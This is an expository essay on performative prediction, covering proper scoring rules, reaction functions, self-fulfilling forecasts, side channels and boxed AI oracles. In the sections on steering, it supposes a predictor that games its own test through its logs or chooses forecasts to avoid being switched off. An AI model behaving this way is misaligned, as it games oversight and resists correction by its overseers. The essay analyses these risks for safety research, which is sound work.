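# Predictors that influence what they predict: side channels, self-fulfilling forecasts and the limits of passive Bayesian learning

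## Passive prediction and the assumption behind it

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or predicted data and has no other means of acting. Weather models are predictors, and so are the models banks use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A language model that has been through only its first round of training is also a predictor, because it takes the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers in statistics and machine learning mostly assume that a predictor takes in data, revises its probabilities and issues a forecast without affecting whether the predicted event happens.

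That picture is wrong for many forecasts, because people read and act on them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), economists took up the problem in the 1950s, while machine learning researchers assumed until recently that a model's predictions could not affect the source of the data.

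### How a predictor learns from data

The standard account of learning from data is Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation, and gives each hypothesis a starting weight, called its prior. After an observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The new weight, called the posterior, is P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D), where H is the hypothesis and D is the data.

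Suppose a town is either in a wet spell, with rain on 80 per cent of days, or in an ordinary one, with rain on 40 per cent. The learner gives the two hypotheses equal weight, so its forecast for the first day is their average, 60 per cent. If it rains that day, the wet hypothesis has 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the ordinary one 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which rescale to two thirds and one third, and the forecast for the next day rises to 67 per cent. A second rainy day raises the weight of the wet hypothesis to 80 per cent and the forecast to 72 per cent. If the third day is dry, the weight of the wet hypothesis falls to 57 per cent, because a dry day has a probability of only 0.2 under that hypothesis and 0.6 under the other.

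Bayes' rule moves probability only among the hypotheses the learner starts with. In the example, both hypotheses give a chance of rain that is the same whether the learner announced 60 per cent or 72. A learner that treats its data as unaffected by its own outputs in this way is a passive learner. Passive learning is still an ideal in current research. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "disinterested" predictor whose target is a passive learner's posterior, meaning a prior conditioned on a fixed dataset.

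The Bayesian picture may describe a language model even though nobody writes out a list of hypotheses for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training text, including what people put on the internet and what engineers scrape and filter. Predicting its output well requires some internal model of the world. A prompt then works as an observation from which the model infers what sort of world would probably have produced that text, and the model continues the text accordingly. The paper also lists rival descriptions, including a loose collection of heuristics, so the Bayesian reading is a hypothesis about these systems and an idealisation of them.

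### Scoring rules and honesty

A forecaster also needs a reason to report what she believes. A scoring rule can provide one by giving her a score that depends on her forecast and the outcome, but some rules reward misreporting. The simplest rule scores her by the probability she gave to whatever occurred. If she believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance and reports p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p). This increases with p, so she does best by reporting a 100 per cent chance of rain.

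According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in this way. Let S(p, q) denote the expected score of someone who reports p when the true probability is q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum. Higher scores are better here, but much of the recent literature reverses the sign and treats scores as penalties.

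Two strictly proper rules matter most. For a forecast probability p, Brier's quadratic rule gives −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. The logarithmic rule gives log p if it happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With a true probability of 0.7, the expected scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Report | Pay the stated probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
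| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

For the quadratic rule the proof takes one line:

S(p, q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest for an even chance and zero for a certainty, and the forecaster cannot change it. The logarithmic rule works the same way, but its penalty for misreporting has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

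Language models learn under the logarithmic rule. In pretraining, the first and largest round of training, developers have the model guess text that people have already written, one fragment at a time. The loss, which training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that gave the fragment 25 per cent incurs a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50 per cent incurs 0.69. This "cross-entropy" loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that the logarithmic score is practical because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what occurred. Developers therefore don't have to compute a probability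 for every other sentence the model might have produced.

### The hidden assumption and the reaction function

The inequality S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) uses the same true probability, q, on both sides, which assumes that changing the forecaster's report from q to p doesn't change the probability of the event. Work on proper scoring rules had generally taken this for granted, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. The assumption is safe in pretraining on a fixed body of text, since the next fragment was written before the model predicted it.

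The assumption is also safe for a meteorologist who writes "70 per cent" in a notebook that nobody opens. It would be safe even if the forecast were published, because a rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas but doesn't affect the weather. But if a newspaper forecasts a run on a particular bank, with depositors rushing to withdraw their money before it is gone, readers with accounts there have a new reason to withdraw, which makes the run more likely. The same forecast would have no such effect if it were kept in a locked drawer. The assumption fails when a forecast reaches people or machines that can affect the event it describes.

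The reaction function f describes this dependence, with f(p) being the true probability of the event once the forecast p is published. For rain, f is constant: if the chance is 0.3, then f(0.1) = f(0.9) = 0.3. For the bank, f rises with p. Suppose that the chance of a run is 5 per cent if no forecast appears, and that publishing a forecast p makes it 0.05 + 0.6p. If an analyst publishes her private estimate of 5 per cent, her forecast is wrong, because f(0.05) = 0.08. If she corrects it to 8 per cent, the true chance rises to 9.8 per cent. Only a forecast of 12.5 per cent is still correct once published, since f(0.125) = 0.125. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point. There can be more than one, and the curve that Oesterheld and colleagues draw for their own bank-run example has three.

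A forecast is performative if releasing it changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning. It deals with models that make predictions about many people at once, so each model leads to its own distribution of future data. The single-event function f is the simplest case. It allows for any amount of uncertainty about other causes, because f(p) is an average over them. But it requires a fact of the matter about how the event's probability would differ under different forecasts, and a forecaster who has only ever released one number may have no data on that.

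When the probability of the event is a function f(p) of the forecaster's report p, the expected quadratic score is −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)). Her report now affects the event's uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)), which she previously could not influence.

### Influence, feedback and steering

Discussions of this subject often treat as one thing three things that can occur separately. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the recurring example of a system that predicts which news stories a reader will click and is judged by its accuracy.

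The website shows people the stories that the system predicts they will click, and some readers' interests change as a result, while others leave. This influence requires only that somebody use the system's output, and it would exist even if the website kept no records.

Suppose next that the website does keep records, and that engineers retrain the system every month on the latest clicks. This month's data then comes from readers whom last month's predictions changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which a model's predictions alter its surroundings and so the data that later versions receive. Feedback can distort what a system learns, but a model that is simply fitted each month to its current readers need not favour one change in those readers over another.

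Steering begins when something selects outputs because of their effects. Suppose the engineers run twenty versions of the system, each with its own group of readers, and after a few months keep the ones that have become most accurate. One version became more accurate because it happened to drive off the readers who were hardest to predict, so the engineers copy it. No one intended this, and no part of the software has to represent a plan for it to happen. A capable system could also steer without anyone comparing versions, by reasoning about the effects of its possible answers and choosing among them accordingly.

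Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a new model's loss after release is the sum of its loss on current data and the change in loss caused by the way its release shifts the data. Reducing the loss on current data is ordinary learning. They call profiting from the shift steering, and a predictor that only observes cannot improve its predictions this way. A lucky shift that was not selected for is better classed as influence, because there is no reason to expect it to continue or grow.

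Feedback therefore creates an opportunity that a predictor may or may not learn to exploit. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to change the readers is "present" if changing them would improve the score. It is "revealed" if the learner, with enough capacity and experience, would come to act on it more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. It is "pursued" if the learner actually acts on it more often than chance.

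To tell steering from mere influence in practice, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes asking whether the system would behave differently if its outputs affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, since a wider pipe would not produce a bigger rock. A thermostat on its own also fails, because it would carry on as before if its heater were swapped for a cooler. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. The same goes for most trained systems. The finished system no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different one, so anyone looking for steering has to examine the training as well as the model.

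When we apply the test to forecasts, sensitivity to f does not prove that an analyst cares whether the bank survives. Even if she wants only to publish a number that will still be correct tomorrow, she must change her report when depositors' reactions change, because the fixed point moves. Bengio and colleagues distinguish forecasting the consequences of one's own output, which an honest predictor may do, from making a prediction in order to bring about some consequence.

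### Why a system that only predicts looked safer

An oracle is a predictor built to answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name, and the idea is part of the debate about what to do with a machine much more intelligent than its makers. Such a machine could do enormous damage if it acted freely on badly specified goals, so confining it to answering questions seemed a modest and sensible precaution.

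Oracles were appealing partly because they could act on the world only through a narrow channel. An oracle has no robots or bank accounts, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the proposal as confinement in a "box" with answers as the only way out. The task was also simple to specify. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, but a proper scoring rule fits on one line. Hubinger and colleagues argue on these grounds that prediction is the easiest objective they know of to train a system to actually pursue. Their argument relies on the system being myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the score of its present forecast. A system that also optimized for later scores might give a poor answer now to make the world easier to predict. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post its author labels as brainstorming, similarly suggests that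 systems that learn by filling in hidden parts of their data could, under certain constraints, become safe and unambitious oracles.

A reliable predictor would be useful because it could forecast an epidemic or the result of an experiment, and people would decide what to do about it.

The doubts are as old as the detailed proposals. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the objection in its current form, which is that an oracle's advice changes the outcomes it is supposed to inform.

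In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes show how this undermines the argument from simplicity. If investors trust an oracle completely, they will buy when it forecasts a rise in share prices and sell when it forecasts a fall, making the forecast come true. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy cannot determine which one the oracle gives. Its makers could ask it to choose whichever is better for humanity, but then they would need to specify what is better for humanity, which they had turned to oracles to avoid.

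## How a forecast reaches the world: intended use and side channels

Computer scientists were trying to confine programs long before anyone proposed confining an oracle. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants the result, but doesn't want the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this leak the confinement problem.

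### Leaks from a confined program

Even if the program cannot open other people's files, it can still leak information to its owner. It can create a temporary file, and the owner can learn something by checking now and then whether the file exists. It can vary what it charges, since the owner gets a copy of the bill. It can also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can decode a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called the machine's changing speed a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all". According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the term had widened by 1999 to include the files as well.

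Cutting the program off from all other programs would stop the leaks, but then it couldn't even ask the operating system for a file. Lampson proposed instead to list every channel and block each one, though he doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Millen had just proved that the core of an experimental operating system satisfied a well-known security model when its designer explained that one process could signal to another by using up the disk quota. The proof didn't cover this channel because the model didn't represent it.

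The same problem arises in working out what a predictor can affect. A side channel is a path from a system's output or operation to the world that its designers did not intend as a way of acting. A path exists if changing the output, or some feature of the computation such as its running time, while keeping everything else the same would change something outside the system. Unlike Lampson's leaks, a side channel does not need to carry a coded message or have anyone waiting to receive it.

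One output can have both intended and unintended effects. When a model forecasts that a patient will get worse, the hospital wants its doctors to act on the forecast, so the path from forecast to treatment is intended use. But the treatment also changes the patient's records, and the hospital may train its next model on them. Unless somebody planned it, this path from forecasts to training data is a side channel.

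Side channels also come up in agent foundations, which studies what it means for a system to learn and act. The field usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and its inputs and outputs are not so clearly separated from the rest of that world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy is also fixed, and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

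Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, treats corruption through side channels as one way this separation fails, distinct from the limited computing power of real machines. One of his examples is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions and does not predict them. Here the world affects the machine, whereas a predictor's influence runs from the machine to the world. Influence runs both ways in another of Wyeth's examples, where an agent's computation overheats its own hardware and the heat causes decisions that the agent did not intend.

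### Five paths from a predictor to the world

The delays and amounts in this table are rough, and individual systems will differ.

| Path | Who or what reacts | Delay | Information passed | Does the effect return to the predictor's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to users | Doctors, lenders, officials | Minutes to months | One number, or a long text | Yes, if later data include outcomes that users changed |
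| Logs and debugging output | Engineers and monitoring programs | Seconds to weeks | Often one number at a time | Often, because engineers control the data |
| Error messages, running time, resource use | Operators and other programs | Milliseconds to hours | From a single bit to thousands of bits per second | Seldom, unless slow or failed cases drop out of the data |
| Forecasts read by other predictors | Programs | Milliseconds to days | The whole forecast | Yes, if both systems affect what they predict |
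| Published text | Readers, publishers, collectors of training data | Months to years | Whole documents | Yes, but mostly to later models |

Users' reactions to a prediction can change the predictor's evidence by changing what happens. For example, a hospital can prevent some readmissions by following up with patients whom a model rated likely to return. Users' reactions can also change which outcomes are recorded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a bank that uses a model's advice to decide on loans. Its later data cover only the loans it approved, so it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

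Logs can give a model's output a very short path back into its own training. Engineers who train a language model watch its loss, which is calculated from the model's output. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers of PaLM, a large Google language model, saw roughly 20 sudden jumps, or spikes, in the loss. They returned to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of text that had triggered it. The model's output thus led people to remove text from its training data. Software now does part of this work. During the training of the open model described in *K2-V2* (2025), one severe spike led to an automatic restart and a Slack message to the team. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that restarts a run or rolls it back when the loss is abnormal.

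Some teams keep the text instead of discarding it. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a training run that skipped the update when a spike occurred and returned the data at random to later batches, which mainly changes the order of the model's evidence. For *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent values and restored an earlier state of the optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the model, but the spikes later returned. The paper attributes the instability to the model and its optimiser, not to individual batches. If that is right, engineers who delete a batch because of its logged loss may be mistaking a fault in the model for a fault in the data.

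Running time and resource use can carry a surprising amount of information. Millen recalls that the Orange Book, the US government's guidelines for evaluating secure computers, treated 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage, while channels in shared hardware can reach thousands. Even at one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes. Capacity matters less for influence than for secrecy, since a time-out message carries only about one bit but may lead an operator to cancel a month's work. Running time could also affect which evidence is collected. For example, a forecasting service might abandon any request that takes more than ten seconds and keep only the finished forecasts for later scoring. If hard questions take longest, they would be missing from the record.

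Lampson's remedy for such channels was "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into them. For instance, the customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system slows the program to an agreed pace. Masking suits running time because nobody needs the running time to vary. Masking can't be applied to a forecast in the same way, because a customer who already knew what the forecast should be wouldn't need a predictor.

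Other programs may read a forecast without its makers knowing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls such programs "undeclared consumers". One team's model writes its predictions to a file or log, and another team uses them as input because they are convenient and time is short. Two systems may also affect each other through the world, even if they share no software. In one of the paper's examples, two investment companies each run a model that predicts the stock market, and an improvement or a bug in one can change how the other bids and buys. Oracles that read one another's answers would be connected more directly.

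Published text is the slowest path and carries the most information. For example, somebody posts an article written by a language model, and a year later a developer collects it along with millions of other pages to train a new model. The new model learns from the article even if the model that wrote it never receives any data about its effects. Readers can also repeat the article's claims in their own words, and a filter that removed every machine-written page would leave those repetitions in place.

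### A weather model that changes its own data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* cites weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common. A weather model's forecasts can still affect the data it receives, because people decide which measurements to give it.

Suppose that 100 stations report temperatures to a model. The model's average squared error is 1 at the 90 stations on flat land and 9 at the 10 in mountain valleys, or 1.8 overall. The model logs its confidence in each forecast, and this is accurately low for the valleys. An engineer looking for broken thermometers reads the log, takes low confidence as a sign of bad readings and drops the 10 valley stations. With only the flat-land stations left, the average error the next month is 1.0.

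The model's remaining data are easier to predict because of something it wrote, but the model has not become better at predicting the weather anywhere. When the engineers retrain it on the 90 stations, its forecasts for the valleys may get worse, and they will have no valley readings to check them against. A passive learner would treat the new data simply as what the stations sent. Neither the model nor the engineer was aiming for this result. The log was accurate, the engineer was trying to clean up the data, and nobody chose the log entries for their effect on her.

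Real forecasting centres face a version of this problem. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) keeps a list of stations whose readings it leaves out when it estimates the current state of the atmosphere, the starting point for each new forecast. One reason for leaving out a station is that its readings differ greatly from the model's values, although the centre acknowledges that the model may be at fault and that listed stations are "not necessarily of poor quality". Analysts review the list every month and run experiments with the model before changing the list.

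Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, found that many of the largest gaps between measured and modelled surface pressure came from stations in alpine valleys. The model's terrain was too coarse to include small valleys, so it placed the stations too high. Once ECMWF's quality control had rejected those readings, the bump in the error statistics disappeared. ECMWF had also been rejecting any single pressure reading that differed from the short-range forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals. Tavolato and Isaksen warn that the forecast itself can be wrong by more than that near the middle of a cyclone. In ECMWF slides on a storm over France on 27 December 1999, the model's pressure was 970 hectopascals where stations measured 963.5, and neighbouring stations supported the lower figure. A strict check can therefore discard good readings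 where the model is most wrong. ECMWF relaxed the check for many instruments in 2009.

### What would make it steering

The valley case becomes steering if some process selects log entries for their effect on the data. Suppose the team builds two versions of the model that make identical temperature forecasts. Version A reports high confidence everywhere, so the engineer leaves its data alone and its average error is 1.8. Version B reports low confidence for the valleys, so she drops those stations from its data and its average error is 1.0. If the team keeps the version with the lower error on its own remaining stations, it will keep B, which did better only because its log led the engineer to drop the valleys. Repeating this selection several times, with small variations on the winner each time, could produce a model that reports low confidence wherever prediction is difficult or just laborious.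 Scoring both versions on all 100 stations would remove B's advantage, because both would have an average error of 1.8.

Suppose the engineer instead responds to low confidence by installing 10 more thermometers in the valleys, where the model predicts just as badly as before. Version B's average error rises to 2.45, so the team keeps version A. The selection process now produces a different log because the log has a different effect, and Kenton and colleagues test for this kind of change. In the original case, with one model and no comparison, the log would be the same whatever the engineer did with it.

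### Borderline cases

If nobody reads a log, its wording is not a side channel, because different wording would change nothing. The log's size can still matter, because if it fills the disk, other programs may fail, much as in Millen's example. A team may also wrongly believe that nobody reads the log. Sculley and colleagues warn that undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless engineers have designed the system to guard against them, for example by restricting access.

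People can react to a forecast that they have never seen. Suppose that a central bank commissions a forecast of a run on a commercial bank and keeps the number secret, but a newspaper reports that the forecast exists. Some depositors panic, and the chance of a run rises from 5 to 8 per cent. Because the depositors don't know the number, the reaction function is flat, with f(p) = 0.08 for every p. The choice of p has no effect on the chance of a run, so a forecaster who knows about the newspaper story can report 8 per cent and be right. Now suppose that the central bank commissions a full forecast only when a quick calculation by the same system suggests a high risk. The existence of the full forecast then reveals something about the system's output, as the temporary file did in Lampson's example, and a different result from the quick calculation could have prevented the panic.

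When engineers switch off a predictor because of its errors, its output has affected the world. The predictor receives no more data, so this effect can't influence its own evidence, but the decision helps determine which predictors stay in use. If all predictors face the same test whatever they output, switching off the worst selects for accuracy and involves no steering. But if a predictor's output can alter its own test, as version B's log did, switching off the worst also favours predictors that make their tests easier. A predictor that chose its forecasts to avoid being switched off would be steering even if it had no competitors.

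## Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A published forecast of a bank run makes the run more likely, but drivers' reactions to a traffic forecast tend to make it less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation system that tells people leaving a concert which road will be fastest. So many of them may take that road that it stops being the fastest.

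A forecast is self-fulfilling where the reaction function f rises, so that a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and self-defeating where f falls, so that a higher forecast makes it less likely.

A self-fulfilling forecast in this sense can still be inaccurate. With the earlier reaction function for a bank run, 0.05 + 0.6p, a forecast of 50 per cent raises the chance of a run from 5 per cent to 35, which is closer to the forecast but still well below it. Suppose an app gives a back road a probability p of staying clear, and the true chance is then f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 90 per cent attracts so many drivers that the road has only an 18 per cent chance of staying clear, but a forecast of 50 per cent is exactly right, even though forecasts for this road are self-defeating. A public forecast is correct when it is a fixed point of the reaction function, meaning that f(p) = p,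 whether the function rises or falls with p.

### The dispute over public forecasts

Morgenstern did not think that economists could find such a forecast. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard, 2010) lists several of the arguments in Morgenstern's 1928 book. He argued that economic data were too few and too varied for statistical analysis, and that the processes behind prices were too irregular. He also objected that people react to forecasts. This objection applied only to the social sciences, since the stars don't react to an astronomer's predictions.

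Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, and Holmes can anticipate that he will, so the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more than two people.

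A correct forecast can exist even if the chain of reactions never ends. Suppose the app begins with 90 per cent for the back road and always replaces its last forecast with the chance that the forecast produced. Its forecasts run 90, 18, 76, 30 and 66 per cent, and continue to alternate above and below 50. Each is a fifth closer to 50 than the last, so they converge on 50. If the app's makers had known f, the app could have announced 50 per cent at the start.

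In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. His example was the imaginary Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, and by the next day the rumour was true. Merton mentioned the opposite kind, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

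Merton's definition is narrower than a rising f, because it requires the forecast to be false at first and later become correct. His main subject was racial prejudice, and one of his cases was the white trade unionist who wanted to keep Black workers out of his union because they broke strikes. Many did break strikes, since the unions' exclusion left them with few other jobs, and the unionist could cite them as proof. Merton countered that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. In terms of the reaction function, the unionist had seen the outcome at only one value of p. He would have had to see it at another value to learn how his own belief affected it.

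Merton thought such prophecies occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) reports his example of a fire-control system, the machinery that aims a gun. If the machinery predicts a miss, it corrects the aim, and the prediction fails although nobody has read it. The mathematics supports Grünbaum, because f describes only how the outcome depends on the forecast, whether through a crowd or a machine.

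The reply to Morgenstern came in two papers from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect it to be. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Both papers showed that a forecaster who could predict correctly in private could also do so in public if f was continuous. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events was getting the private forecast right.

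### Why a correct forecast exists

For a single event, the proof uses the intermediate value theorem. Suppose f is continuous, and let g(p) = f(p) − p be the amount by which the true probability exceeds the forecast. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since g is also continuous, it must equal 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. A forecast of that p is correct because f(p) = p.

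A forecast for three candidates is a list such as 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the argument about crossing zero no longer works. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which holds in any number of dimensions. According to the theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) The possible forecasts form a filled-in triangle, which is closed, bounded and convex.

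The shape of f also determines how many correct forecasts there can be. If f is continuous and decreasing throughout, there is exactly one, because f(p) − p also decreases and can cross zero only once. Morgenstern's self-defeating forecasts are therefore the simpler case in theory. If f is increasing, there may be several, but only if f is steep enough, because between two fixed points f must rise by as much as p does, which makes its average slope there 1. If a change in the forecast always changes f by a smaller amount, there is only one correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use Banach's fixed-point theorem to generalize this result to any number of outcomes.

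A correct forecast may exist and still be hard to find. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. In the back-road example, suppose that only half as many drivers respond to the app, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. The correct forecast is now 64 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent, which would be correct if everyone responded, would be wrong by 20 percentage points.

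Palacio-Vera's model replaces the single reaction function with a crowd of people who revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, the outcome settles, and a forecaster who can predict it privately can also predict it publicly without knowing how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, whether a public forecast comes true depends on the forecaster's credibility. A forecaster whom everyone believes can be right in public even if no correct private forecast was possible, because her announcement gives people something to agree on.

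In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) reached a more pessimistic result for a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction might not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster used only a very narrow class of data. The conditions of Brouwer's theorem are harder to meet in a whole economy than in a single market.

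### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that uses an AI to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. Once the newspaper has published the forecast p, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast of 0 leads to an 8.1 per cent chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 leads to a 94.6 per cent chance. The forecast is correct at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, where the product of the three brackets is zero.

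The slopes at these points show what happens to a forecast that is slightly off. The slope of f is

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

At each fixed point two of the three products vanish, which leaves

- f′(0.1) = 1 − 1.5(−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4
- f′(0.6) = 1 − 1.5(0.5)(−0.3) = 1.225
- f′(0.9) = 1 − 1.5(0.8)(0.3) = 0.64

Suppose the newspaper covers a large number of similar banks. It publishes one forecast for all of them, counts the share that suffer runs and publishes that share as its next forecast. Depositors react to each forecast as if it were the first. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope there. In one round, a distance of one percentage point shrinks to 0.4 points near 0.1 and to 0.64 points near 0.9, but grows to 1.225 points near 0.6, so the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 are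 stable and the one at 0.6 is unstable. The table shows the newspaper's forecasts from two starting points, one on each side of 0.6.

| Forecast number | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 11 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The first sequence continues towards 0.1 and the second towards 0.9. Each step corrects a small error, about two percentage points at first, and nobody at the newspaper is aiming for either result. Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise describe a stable model as a fixed point of repeated retraining. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would be correct, so the newspaper would have no reason to change it, but even the slightest error would send later forecasts towards 0.1 or 0.9.

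Merton's bank would fit this curve. While depositors put the chance of a run at 10 per cent, they are right and the bank is fairly safe. If a rumour pushes their estimate above 60 per cent, the estimate keeps rising towards 90 per cent, and whoever spread the rumour can cite the resulting bank failures as proof.

A self-consistent forecast therefore exists, but there may be more than one. If the newspaper publishes 10 per cent, about 10 banks in every 100 suffer runs, and if it publishes 90 per cent, about 90 do. Both forecasts are exactly right, so accuracy does not settle which to publish, just as it did not for Rubi and Johannes's share-price oracle, even though about 80 more banks in every 100 suffer runs under the second forecast. A scoring rule may still rank the two, but not by whether they are correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*,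 writes that the trouble with such self-consistent answers is "not existence but multiplicity", and worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing among them. He proposes having the system report a set of values so that it has nothing to choose.

### Reactions that jump

The existence proof fails if f can jump, and institutions often make it jump by acting on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level.

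Suppose some students have a 50 per cent chance of graduating without a tutor and an 80 per cent chance with one, and the school provides a tutor whenever the forecast is below 60 per cent. The chance of graduating given a forecast p is then f(p) = 0.8 for p below 0.6 and f(p) = 0.5 otherwise. No forecast is correct. A forecast of 50 per cent gets the student a tutor, which raises the chance to 80 per cent, while a forecast of 80 per cent leaves the student without a tutor and with a 50 per cent chance. The graph of f jumps from above the diagonal f(p) = p to below it at p = 0.6, without touching it.

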